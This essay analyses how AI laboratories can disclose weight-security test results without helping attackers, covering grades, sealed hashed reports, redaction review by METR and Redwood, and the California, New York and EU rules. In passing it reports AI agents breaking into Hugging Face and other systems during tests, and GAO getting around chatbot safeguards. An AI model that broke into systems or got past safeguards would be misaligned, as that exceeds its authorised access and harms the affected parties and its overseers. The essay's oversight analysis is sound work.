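When a laboratory chooses which topics to cover in each security report, readers can draw inferences from its choices. If it discusses its suppliers in spring and omits them in autumn, for example, readers may wonder what has happened to the suppliers. Requiring it to answer the same questions every time prevents such inferences. But a fixed list of questions also makes it easier to compare old and new answers to see what changed, and it makes a blank answer more noticeable.

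*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list for reports on whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its questions include how many items a test contained, which version of the model the testers used, and what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent third party and prints a statement from that party, so no question has to go unanswered.

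A disclosure checklist for model weight security could cover who did the testing, what access they started with, how long they had and what would have counted as a failure. These details describe the test more than the defences, so publishing them adds little risk. They are very useful to outsiders, because a pass means much more if the testers had an employee's account and four weeks than if they had an afternoon.

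The list should also include the question of whether the method has changed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the company's public tally of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Three of the totals were lower in November than in October because the company had stopped counting many duplicates it had found and some findings it had withdrawn. Without the note on that page, a reader might have thought that some projects had rejected Anthropic's reports.

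A fixed list of questions omits whatever nobody thought to ask, so a laboratory could answer every question honestly and never mention the most alarming thing that happened that year. Adding a final question, "Is there anything else we should know?", would let the laboratory volunteer bad news, but readers would again be studying what it chose to mention. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a clear report on a weak test could do well.

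### Coarse grades

The fictional laboratory with eight control areas made three statements in a year, which together cut an attacker's average search from 4.5 checks to 1. If it had instead said each time that it had "one or more serious findings, all under repair", the attacker would still have eight areas to search. The average search would remain 4.5 checks, and the chance of reaching the weakness without raising an alarm would remain 71 percent.

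That example assumes the attacker already knows a weakness exists. An attacker who thought the chance of a weakness was only 30 percent would expect to succeed 21 percent of the time before reading the sentence and 71 percent of the time after. So the sentence doesn't help anyone find the weakness, but it might persuade someone to start looking. I don't think any honest wording avoids this.

 The words "all under repair" limit the damage, because the attacker can't tell how long the weakness will last.

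Grades make accumulation and differencing harder because changes too small to alter the laboratory's grade don't appear. But grades fail when someone explains them. For example, a press officer who follows the grade by thanking the engineers working on staff accounts reveals the area involved. Similarly, in Al Ameen's experiment with vaguer wording, one sentence he left unchanged still let the language models approximate a hidden fact about a firm's hiring.

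How much useful detail a grade loses depends on where its boundaries are. A laboratory that barely passed gets the same grade as one that passed easily, and the nuclear regulator's Green category can include both a failed defence and a trivial fault.

### The most that a series of grades can reveal

If a laboratory publishes one of k grades in each of T releases, there are k^T possible series of grades. A reader learns which of them occurred and nothing more, so the information has a ceiling:

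information revealed ≤ T × log₂(k) bits

| Format over two years | Releases | Possible series | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades, once a year | 2 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Three grades, every quarter | 8 | 6,561 | 12.7 bits |
| Three grades, every quarter, sometimes late | 8 | 1,679,616 | 20.7 bits |

In the third row, each grade can be released on time or late, so each release has six possible outcomes. Anything else that varies, such as a footnote or the choice of adjective, raises the ceiling in the same way.

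The ceiling holds whatever else the attacker knows, so it also covers joint revelation and linkage. The amount actually revealed is usually lower. If a laboratory has a 90 percent chance of one grade and a 5 percent chance of each of the other two, independently each quarter, eight releases reveal about 4.6 bits on average.

The ceiling on bits is useful for comparing formats, but a low ceiling doesn't make a statement safe, because bits don't measure harm. An attacker who has narrowed the weakness down to two systems needs only one more bit, which a single pass or fail result for either system would supply. Another attacker could learn 12 bits about how a laboratory's grades rose and fell over two years and be no closer to obtaining its weights.

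### Fixed dates and waiting for repairs

A laboratory that always publishes on the same dates removes the timing signal in the table's third row. The format fails when the laboratory misses a date. Leaving a long gap between the end of testing and the publication date makes a miss less likely but delays the news. Some incidents put other people in danger and can't wait for the next date, so readers will learn something from the timing of those announcements.

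Waiting until a weakness has been repaired makes the conclusions readers draw from combining statements less useful, because the weakness is probably gone, but readers can still combine them. Software companies have long delayed disclosure in a similar way. According to Anthropic, they usually disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that users have time to install the patch.

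Users need that time because a patch is "a roadmap to the bug", as Anthropic wrote when introducing its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model built one working attack on already patched Linux flaws in under a day, for less than $2,000. A laboratory's repairs to its own network are not public in this way, but the same flaw may remain in a system the laboratory forgot about, or at another company that uses the same product.

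Repairs can also take a long time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 percent. Many of these projects have far fewer staff than a leading laboratory, which should be able to fix its own systems faster. But if a laboratory could wait indefinitely for repairs before disclosing flaws, the public would hear first about those that are easy to fix and might never hear about the hardest ones.

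A deadline would prevent that, but it would be reckless to publish the details of a route to the weights that is still open just because 90 days had passed. At the deadline, the laboratory could say only that a repair is overdue. It could then publish the details on the first scheduled publication date after the repair, so that the timing doesn't reveal the day of the repair.

### Pooling results across laboratories

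In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested four AI platforms' safeguards against misuse. The tests did not cover weight security, but the way GAO published the results shows the limits of pooling. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the platforms as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then presents their results under randomly assigned letters, A to D. GAO gave two platforms a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about the electricity grid.

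GAO got around the safeguards of all four platforms and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. The letters hid nothing about the main result, because all four had failed.

The letters hid which platform produced which plan. There are 24 ways to match four names to four letters. If one company mentioned that its test had been about the grid, 12 would remain. If a second said the same, 4 would remain, and readers could work out that the other two platforms had received the bomb scenario, even though their owners had said nothing.

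FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh on a discussion of more than 300 prompts with a company he didn't name. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had reviewed 325 responses, so Walsh was probably talking about OpenAI. Knowing this doesn't help an attacker, and GAO withheld the prompts and the methods it used to get past the safeguards.

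Hiding the names also made people less likely to compare the platforms. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests did not support such comparisons.

Pooling findings hides their source better when there are many possible sources. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes mock attacks by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, on organisations that it didn't name. At "Organization B", the security team isolated the first three compromised machines within 20 minutes, but once testing resumed, the testers still found routes to privileged systems. CISA could publish these details without identifying Organization B because, unlike a leading AI laboratory, it could be any of a great many organisations.

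The public also loses a lot. Customers can't tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, and the careless one benefits most from the arrangement.

### One wording for every refusal

Journalists and legislators will ask questions that the format doesn't cover. Suppose a laboratory denies 90 percent of the false rumours about its security and declines to comment on the other false ones and all the true ones. A reader who thought a rumour had a 10 percent chance of being true should raise that to 53 percent when the laboratory declines to comment. If the laboratory gave the same refusal to every rumour, the reader's estimate would stay at 10 percent. The FBI used the same approach when it withheld the processing notes for all 42 "No Records" answers in *Shapiro*.

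Even a refusal with standard wording can reveal the hidden answer if the decision to refuse depends on that answer. Suppose an auditor scores weaknesses from 1 to 5 and has announced that the worst score among laboratories A, B and C was a 5. A journalist asks for the worst score among A and B. If that is also 5, the auditor can answer without exposing C, whose score could be anything. If it is lower, the answer would show that C had the 5, so the auditor refuses. But the journalist can follow the same reasoning and infer from the refusal that C had the 5.

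The auditor should have refused in both cases, because one of the possible answers would expose C. UT Austin's *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, calls this approach simulatable auditing. Anyone who knows the earlier questions and answers could predict the refusal, so it reveals nothing about the hidden data.

This rule has serious drawbacks. The laboratory cannot deny false and damaging rumours, and it has to refuse many questions whose answers would have been harmless. It will be tempted to make exceptions when the news is good, and after a few of those, people will infer from a refusal that the news is bad.

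### Checking each draft against the record

A reviewer can also compare each draft with everything already released, including auditors' and regulators' statements and outside records such as job adverts. This is the only one of these formats that deals directly with linkage to other people's documents. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes the equivalent for databases, where the system checks its past responses before answering a new question.

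The reviewer needs to ask what an attacker would know after the release, as well as how much the draft adds. In the eight-area example, a rule that at least four areas must remain possible would have allowed the first statement but not the second. Any result for two of the four remaining areas would leave fewer than four, so the reviewer could have refused the second statement without looking at the test results. The refusal would therefore have revealed nothing about the weakness.

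Organisations find this kind of review hard to sustain. GAO's *Information Environment* found that parts of the US Defense Department had not consistently assessed the risks to their operations from publicly accessible digital information, and that the department's security specialists had collaborated little on the problem. Even a diligent reviewer can't know what private information an attacker has, or what diagram a contractor will show at a conference next year. Review also delays publication and lets the reviewer call an embarrassing sentence dangerous, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

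### Sealed reports

A sealed report lets a laboratory fix the text of a finding now and publish it later. The laboratory uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

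1. The auditor finishes the full report and stops editing it.
2. The auditor generates a long random value and attaches it to the text.
3. The auditor computes the hash of the two together and publishes it somewhere that the laboratory can't alter.
4. The auditor keeps the report and the random value secret until the opening date.
5. On that date the auditor publishes both, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

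The random value stops people from guessing the sealed text. If the text were just "the serious weakness is in area 6", an attacker could hash the eight possible sentences and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random value added, the attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each sentence.

Anthropic already seals its findings about other people's software, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. The ledger shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project. Anthropic then adds the severity, and it names the project when the disclosure period ends. Its list of sealed fields doesn't include a random value, which would make guessing harder, but the long technical descriptions should make most of the documents hard to guess anyway.

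A matching hash shows that the text existed by the time readers could first see the hash and hasn't changed since. After a theft, for example, a laboratory couldn't rewrite an audit that had identified the risk without detection. However, the "date committed" in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so a match doesn't confirm that date.

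A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true, complete or competent. Until someone opens the report, outsiders can't tell whether it contains anything, and Anthropic says of its own sealed files that "they could be empty". The laboratory might never open it. It could also seal two reports with opposite conclusions and later open whichever suited it, so each scheduled audit should have exactly one hash.

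One hash per audit is also safer than one per finding, because attackers could infer from twelve new hashes in March that the auditor found many weaknesses that month. If the auditor then opened only the sections on repaired weaknesses, attackers could work out from the closed sections where the unrepaired ones were. It is safer to open the whole report after the last repair, once a reviewer has checked it against everything published in the meantime.

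### Using the formats together

| Format | What it makes harder | How it fails | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Inference from the choice of topics | Answers are easy to compare, and blanks stand out | Anything nobody thought to ask |
| Coarse grades | Accumulation and differencing | Someone explains the grade | Small changes and near misses |
| Fixed dates | Inference from timing | Missed dates and emergencies | Recent news |
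| Publication after repair | Using what the statements reveal | The flaw survives elsewhere, or the repair never ends | Early warning |
| Pooled results | Linking a result to a laboratory | Small pools, unanimous results and outside clues | Any comparison between laboratories |
| One wording for refusals | Inference from silence | Exceptions for good news | Harmless answers and denials of false rumours |
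| Review against the record | All five mechanisms, for documents the reviewer knows about | Private knowledge and later documents | Speed, and whatever a cautious reviewer cuts |
| Sealed report | Any combination that needs the details, until it opens | Nobody opens it, or its contents are poor | The details, until it opens |

The statement below, from the fictional laboratory Tarnbrook, uses all of these except pooling. Only the grade and the answer to question 5 should vary from one statement to the next. If that holds, four statements over two years can reveal at most 10.3 bits before anyone opens a sealed report.

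> **Tarnbrook weight security statement, 15 July**
>
> An outside firm, whose fee did not depend on the result, carried out the test. It imitated a skilled criminal group with an ordinary employee's account and four weeks to work. A serious finding was any weakness that could help such a group copy our model weights. The result was "one or more serious findings, all under repair". The other possible results were "no serious findings" and "one or more serious findings, with a repair more than 90 days old". Neither the test nor the grades have changed since our last statement. The testers have sealed the full report and published its hash, and they will open the whole report on the first statement date after we finish every repair. We do not discuss individual findings, controls or rumours, whether or not there is anything to discuss. A reviewer has checked this statement against our earlier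 statements and other public records. Our next statement is due on 15 January.

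## Who decides what is redacted, and who checks

Readers of Tarnbrook's statement have to trust whoever decided what to leave out, which is usually the laboratory itself. The laboratory may be right that a passage would help an attacker who combined it with other facts, but it is also the party that the passage would embarrass. Readers can't tell from a redaction whether it was made for security or to avoid embarrassment.

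Suppose a laboratory's full report contains 20 passages that would help an attacker and 80 that would only embarrass the company. If it redacts all 20 dangerous passages and a quarter of the embarrassing ones, half of its 40 redactions serve only to prevent embarrassment. If it redacts only one in twenty of the embarrassing ones, the share falls to 4 in 24. A reader who doesn't know how many passages were dangerous can't work out this share by counting redactions, so someone has to read the full text.

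When a US agency withholds a record, a judge can read it, although most judges defer to the agency. No judge reviews what a laboratory redacts from its own voluntary report, so any check usually has to come from an outsider to whom the laboratory gives access.

### Four reviews on different terms

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked under four quite different sets of terms between October 2025 and October 2026.

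The earliest of these reviews covered a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted text from the public version if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit. METR and an internal team assigned to criticise the report received both the redacted and unredacted versions.

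METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answered four questions about the redactions: what they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that there were no unmarked cuts.

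A redaction can be justified and still hide something important. Anthropic withheld its estimate of how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR agreed that the figure should be withheld, but because it had relied on the figure, it recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing. The final public version disclosed that METR had received an estimate but did not give the number. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

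METR's access also improved the report. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning, an answer that a member of the public would not have received. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Anthropic kept a good deal of control. It checked METR's review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, though it changed nothing. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of important assumptions, and had managed to interview only one employee to test them by the time it published. The redactions concerned training methods and research, not weight security. The review is therefore good evidence that an outsider can judge a claim of commercial sensitivity, but it provides little evidence about whether METR could judge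 a claim that some detail would help someone steal the weights.

METR (2025) planned to combine its assessments of several companies into public reports on the whole industry. It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared non-public information, METR wrote each a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

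METR's report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This one sentence covers all four companies, so it gives an attacker almost nothing to combine. But it relies on METR's judgment of what was important. Companies removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't think these redactions warranted a qualification.

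Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies, with no sign of the others. Nothing suggests this happened. The option probably made companies more willing to join, and it protects a company that leaves for an innocent reason from the suspicion a public withdrawal would cause. But it also means the report can't show how typical its four participants were.

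METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the terms it offered and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. A careful author might also omit such claims about a company it didn't depend on, so readers can't tell how much information they lost because of the relationship.

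The terms were narrower when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated a July 2026 cyber test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI limited the investigation to activity from 7 to 13 July and to seven questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators first had two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. They could not query the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August. Critics objected that OpenAI could also redact the findings, and said that such a review should not be called independent.

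The limits on scope probably mattered more than any redaction. If OpenAI had allowed a question about the wider pattern and then blacked out the answer, readers would have seen the redaction. OpenAI did not allow the question, and readers could see that gap only because the investigators published the limits they had worked under.

The fourth set of terms applied to a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring of its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they had to use its devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story from 22 October, reports that OpenAI received the full findings in 61 pages.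 The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions.

| Review | Who saw the full material | Who could redact | What the reviewers could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | METR, an internal review team and technical staff more broadly | Anthropic | Whether the redactions were justified and important, after Anthropic had checked the text for leaks |
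| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR saw what each company chose to share | Each company, for its own non-public facts | Whatever METR concluded, without company approval, plus a note on important redactions |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | METR and Redwood, for one week's activity | OpenAI, according to critics | Answers to seven agreed questions, and the limits they had worked under |
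| Pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | METR, Redwood and OpenAI | OpenAI | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions |

The pilot at OpenAI gave reviewers deep access and little freedom to publish. This is easier to defend than it would be for a report on sabotage risk, because the reviewers were looking for weaknesses in safeguards that OpenAI was using at the time. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The danger of releasing the details can explain why the summary was short, but not why the reviewers couldn't tell readers whether OpenAI had redacted anything from it, since a sentence saying "OpenAI removed two passages" wouldn't help an attacker.

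### Anthropic's rules and its August report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Public safety covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm, so it could include redactions based on a mosaic argument. The list isn't exhaustive, and the policy has no equivalent of the ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment. But Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists, and try to give a brief reason for it, though the reason will often be very general.

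Marking a redaction reveals a little information. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix called only "[Appendix redacted]", between one on the company's protection levels and one on model weight security. A reader might guess that the redacted appendix was also about security. That guess is weak because the next item in the list is about the company's models, and an attacker would gain very little even if it were right. Omitting the appendix and renumbering the others would have hidden even this, but readers would have had no reason to ask about it.

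The policy requires an outside review of a whole Risk Report only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy or its Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this second condition. The Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission, can also ask for a review when neither condition is met.

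If a review takes place, its terms are better for readers than the OpenAI pilot's. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights, and Anthropic specifies that sensitivity alone is not a reason to withhold something. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They answer the same four questions about redactions that METR answered in 2025. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days.

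Since July 2026, different reviewers may read different sections, provided that somebody reads each one. This is sensible when a report covers both biology and computer security, but it is a poor way to check a mosaic claim. Suppose Anthropic redacted a sentence about staffing because it would reveal a weakness when combined with a sentence in the security appendix. A reviewer who had read only the staffing section might think the sentence harmless and the redaction unjustified, while one who had read only the appendix wouldn't know about the staffing sentence. At least one reviewer would need to read both sections and have a good knowledge of what was already public.

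Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, objected that under the February 2026 version Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, with independent review "only triggered under narrow conditions". Anthropic has since addressed part of this objection. The Trust gained its power to request reviews in April, and the duty to disclose redactions became explicit in July. But the conditions for a compulsory review are as narrow as before, and Anthropic could redact as much as it liked from a report on a less capable model without triggering one.

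The August 2026 Risk Report did not require an outside review, because Anthropic had concluded that none of its models crossed the threshold for automated research. The Trust had not asked for one either. In thezvi's view, the Trust should ask for one next time at the latest. The February report had received more outside attention. METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research, then published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix explaining the differences.

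Anthropic had one of its own models review part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it look for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. The 24-minute review called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned. It said Anthropic could have published a more abstract account instead. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair, but kept the incident out of the public version.

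A company's own model is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer. Anthropic trained this one, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish the result. But its criticism is more convincing than praise would be, because the company could have removed it. Readers also learned from the criticism that the hidden passage was important and that a vaguer version might have been possible, which they could not have learned from the redaction alone. Al Ameen's experiment with vaguer wording somewhat supports the idea that an abstract account can be safe. Whether one would have been safe here depends on what happened in the incident, which no independent reader has reported on.

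Anthropic employees who receive the full Risk Report are another check, because they can complain anonymously if they think the public version misleads. The policy protects them from retaliation and stops the company from using non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. An employee could therefore say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, but proving it would be harder, because that would presumably mean disclosing the confidential passage.

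### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

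New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the state's attorney general see a developer's full safety protocol on request, except what federal law required the developer to withhold. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, and the two laws' redaction rules now appear to be much the same.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. The code doesn't require them to tell the public about each removal. With narrow exceptions,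 they must give the full documents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Act's underlying duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce them a year later.

| Rules | Permitted reasons | What the developer must tell the public | The full text | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The character of and reason for a redaction, where possible | The developer keeps it for five years | 1 January 2026 |
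| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently much the same as California's | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Keeping safeguards effective, commercial sensitivity | No explanation of each removal | The AI Office receives it | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy, and others | That each redaction exists, with a brief reason if possible | At least 200 employees receive it, and sometimes outside reviewers | 8 July 2026 |

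California and the EU each have half of a good system. In California, the public learns that a redaction exists and roughly why, but no official automatically reads the redacted text. In the EU, an official can read the whole document, but the public may not know that anything is missing. Each could add the other half without weakening security much, provided that the regulator could keep the documents safe.

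California's five-year rule is still useful because it lets somebody check a redaction after an incident. If thieves copied a developer's model weights through a weakness it had redacted two years earlier, an investigator with legal powers could obtain the unredacted original and see whether the developer had been protecting a repair or hiding its failure to make one. The law requires only the developer to keep a copy, so a sealed report would add some protection against later editing.

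The statutory rules may not cover the documents that outsiders read most closely. California's redaction rule applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic writes that it addresses requirements like those of SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a voluntary Risk Report could fall outside the rule. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even outside those documents. A prosecutor would probably find it easier to prove that a published sentence was false than that a redaction made a true sentence misleading.

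### Why laboratories want control

Laboratories have good reasons to control what reviewers release. A reviewer who holds the unredacted report is one more person attackers can target to get it. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. In 2025, METR accepted that it was reasonable for Anthropic to check METR's text for confidential material.

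But these reasons justify control over documents more than control over conclusions. OpenAI's rule that devices stay in the building protects its secrets without affecting the reviewers' conclusions. Checking what reviewers write for leaks is harder to separate from checking it for criticism, because a reviewer can reveal a secret while explaining why it matters. A company could say which words it objects to and why, and let the reviewer rewrite them. If they can't agree, the reviewer should at least be able to say publicly that they disagreed.

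Anthropic also points out that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for example by committing in advance to work with them, to show that there is demand. Critics of the Hugging Face review want a stronger body, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission. A reviewer with legal powers could ask its own questions and would not lose access by publishing unwelcome findings. Only legislators can create such a body, so for now a reviewer who refuses a laboratory's terms may get no access.

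Preparing for an outside review, even a voluntary one, can lead a company to find what it has missed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, in summer 2026, covered 141,006 test runs and found three. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the company had not fully answered whether those were the only ones. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that its search had missed. METR had not yet read any of the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts.

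Laboratories could let reviewers report on redactions at very little risk by agreeing on the questions beforehand:

1. Did you see the full text and everything else you asked for?
2. Does every redaction fit the reason given for it?
3. Would the missing text change a reasonable reader's conclusion?

Three yes-or-no answers reveal at most 3 bits, whatever the report contains. The laboratory would have to accept the questions before the review began and give up the right to withdraw them. Otherwise, readers could infer nothing if the review never appeared. From a "yes" to the third question, a customer or legislator would learn that the public version was not enough to rely on. That answer would be uncomfortable for the laboratory and might interest an attacker, but it wouldn't reveal where to look.
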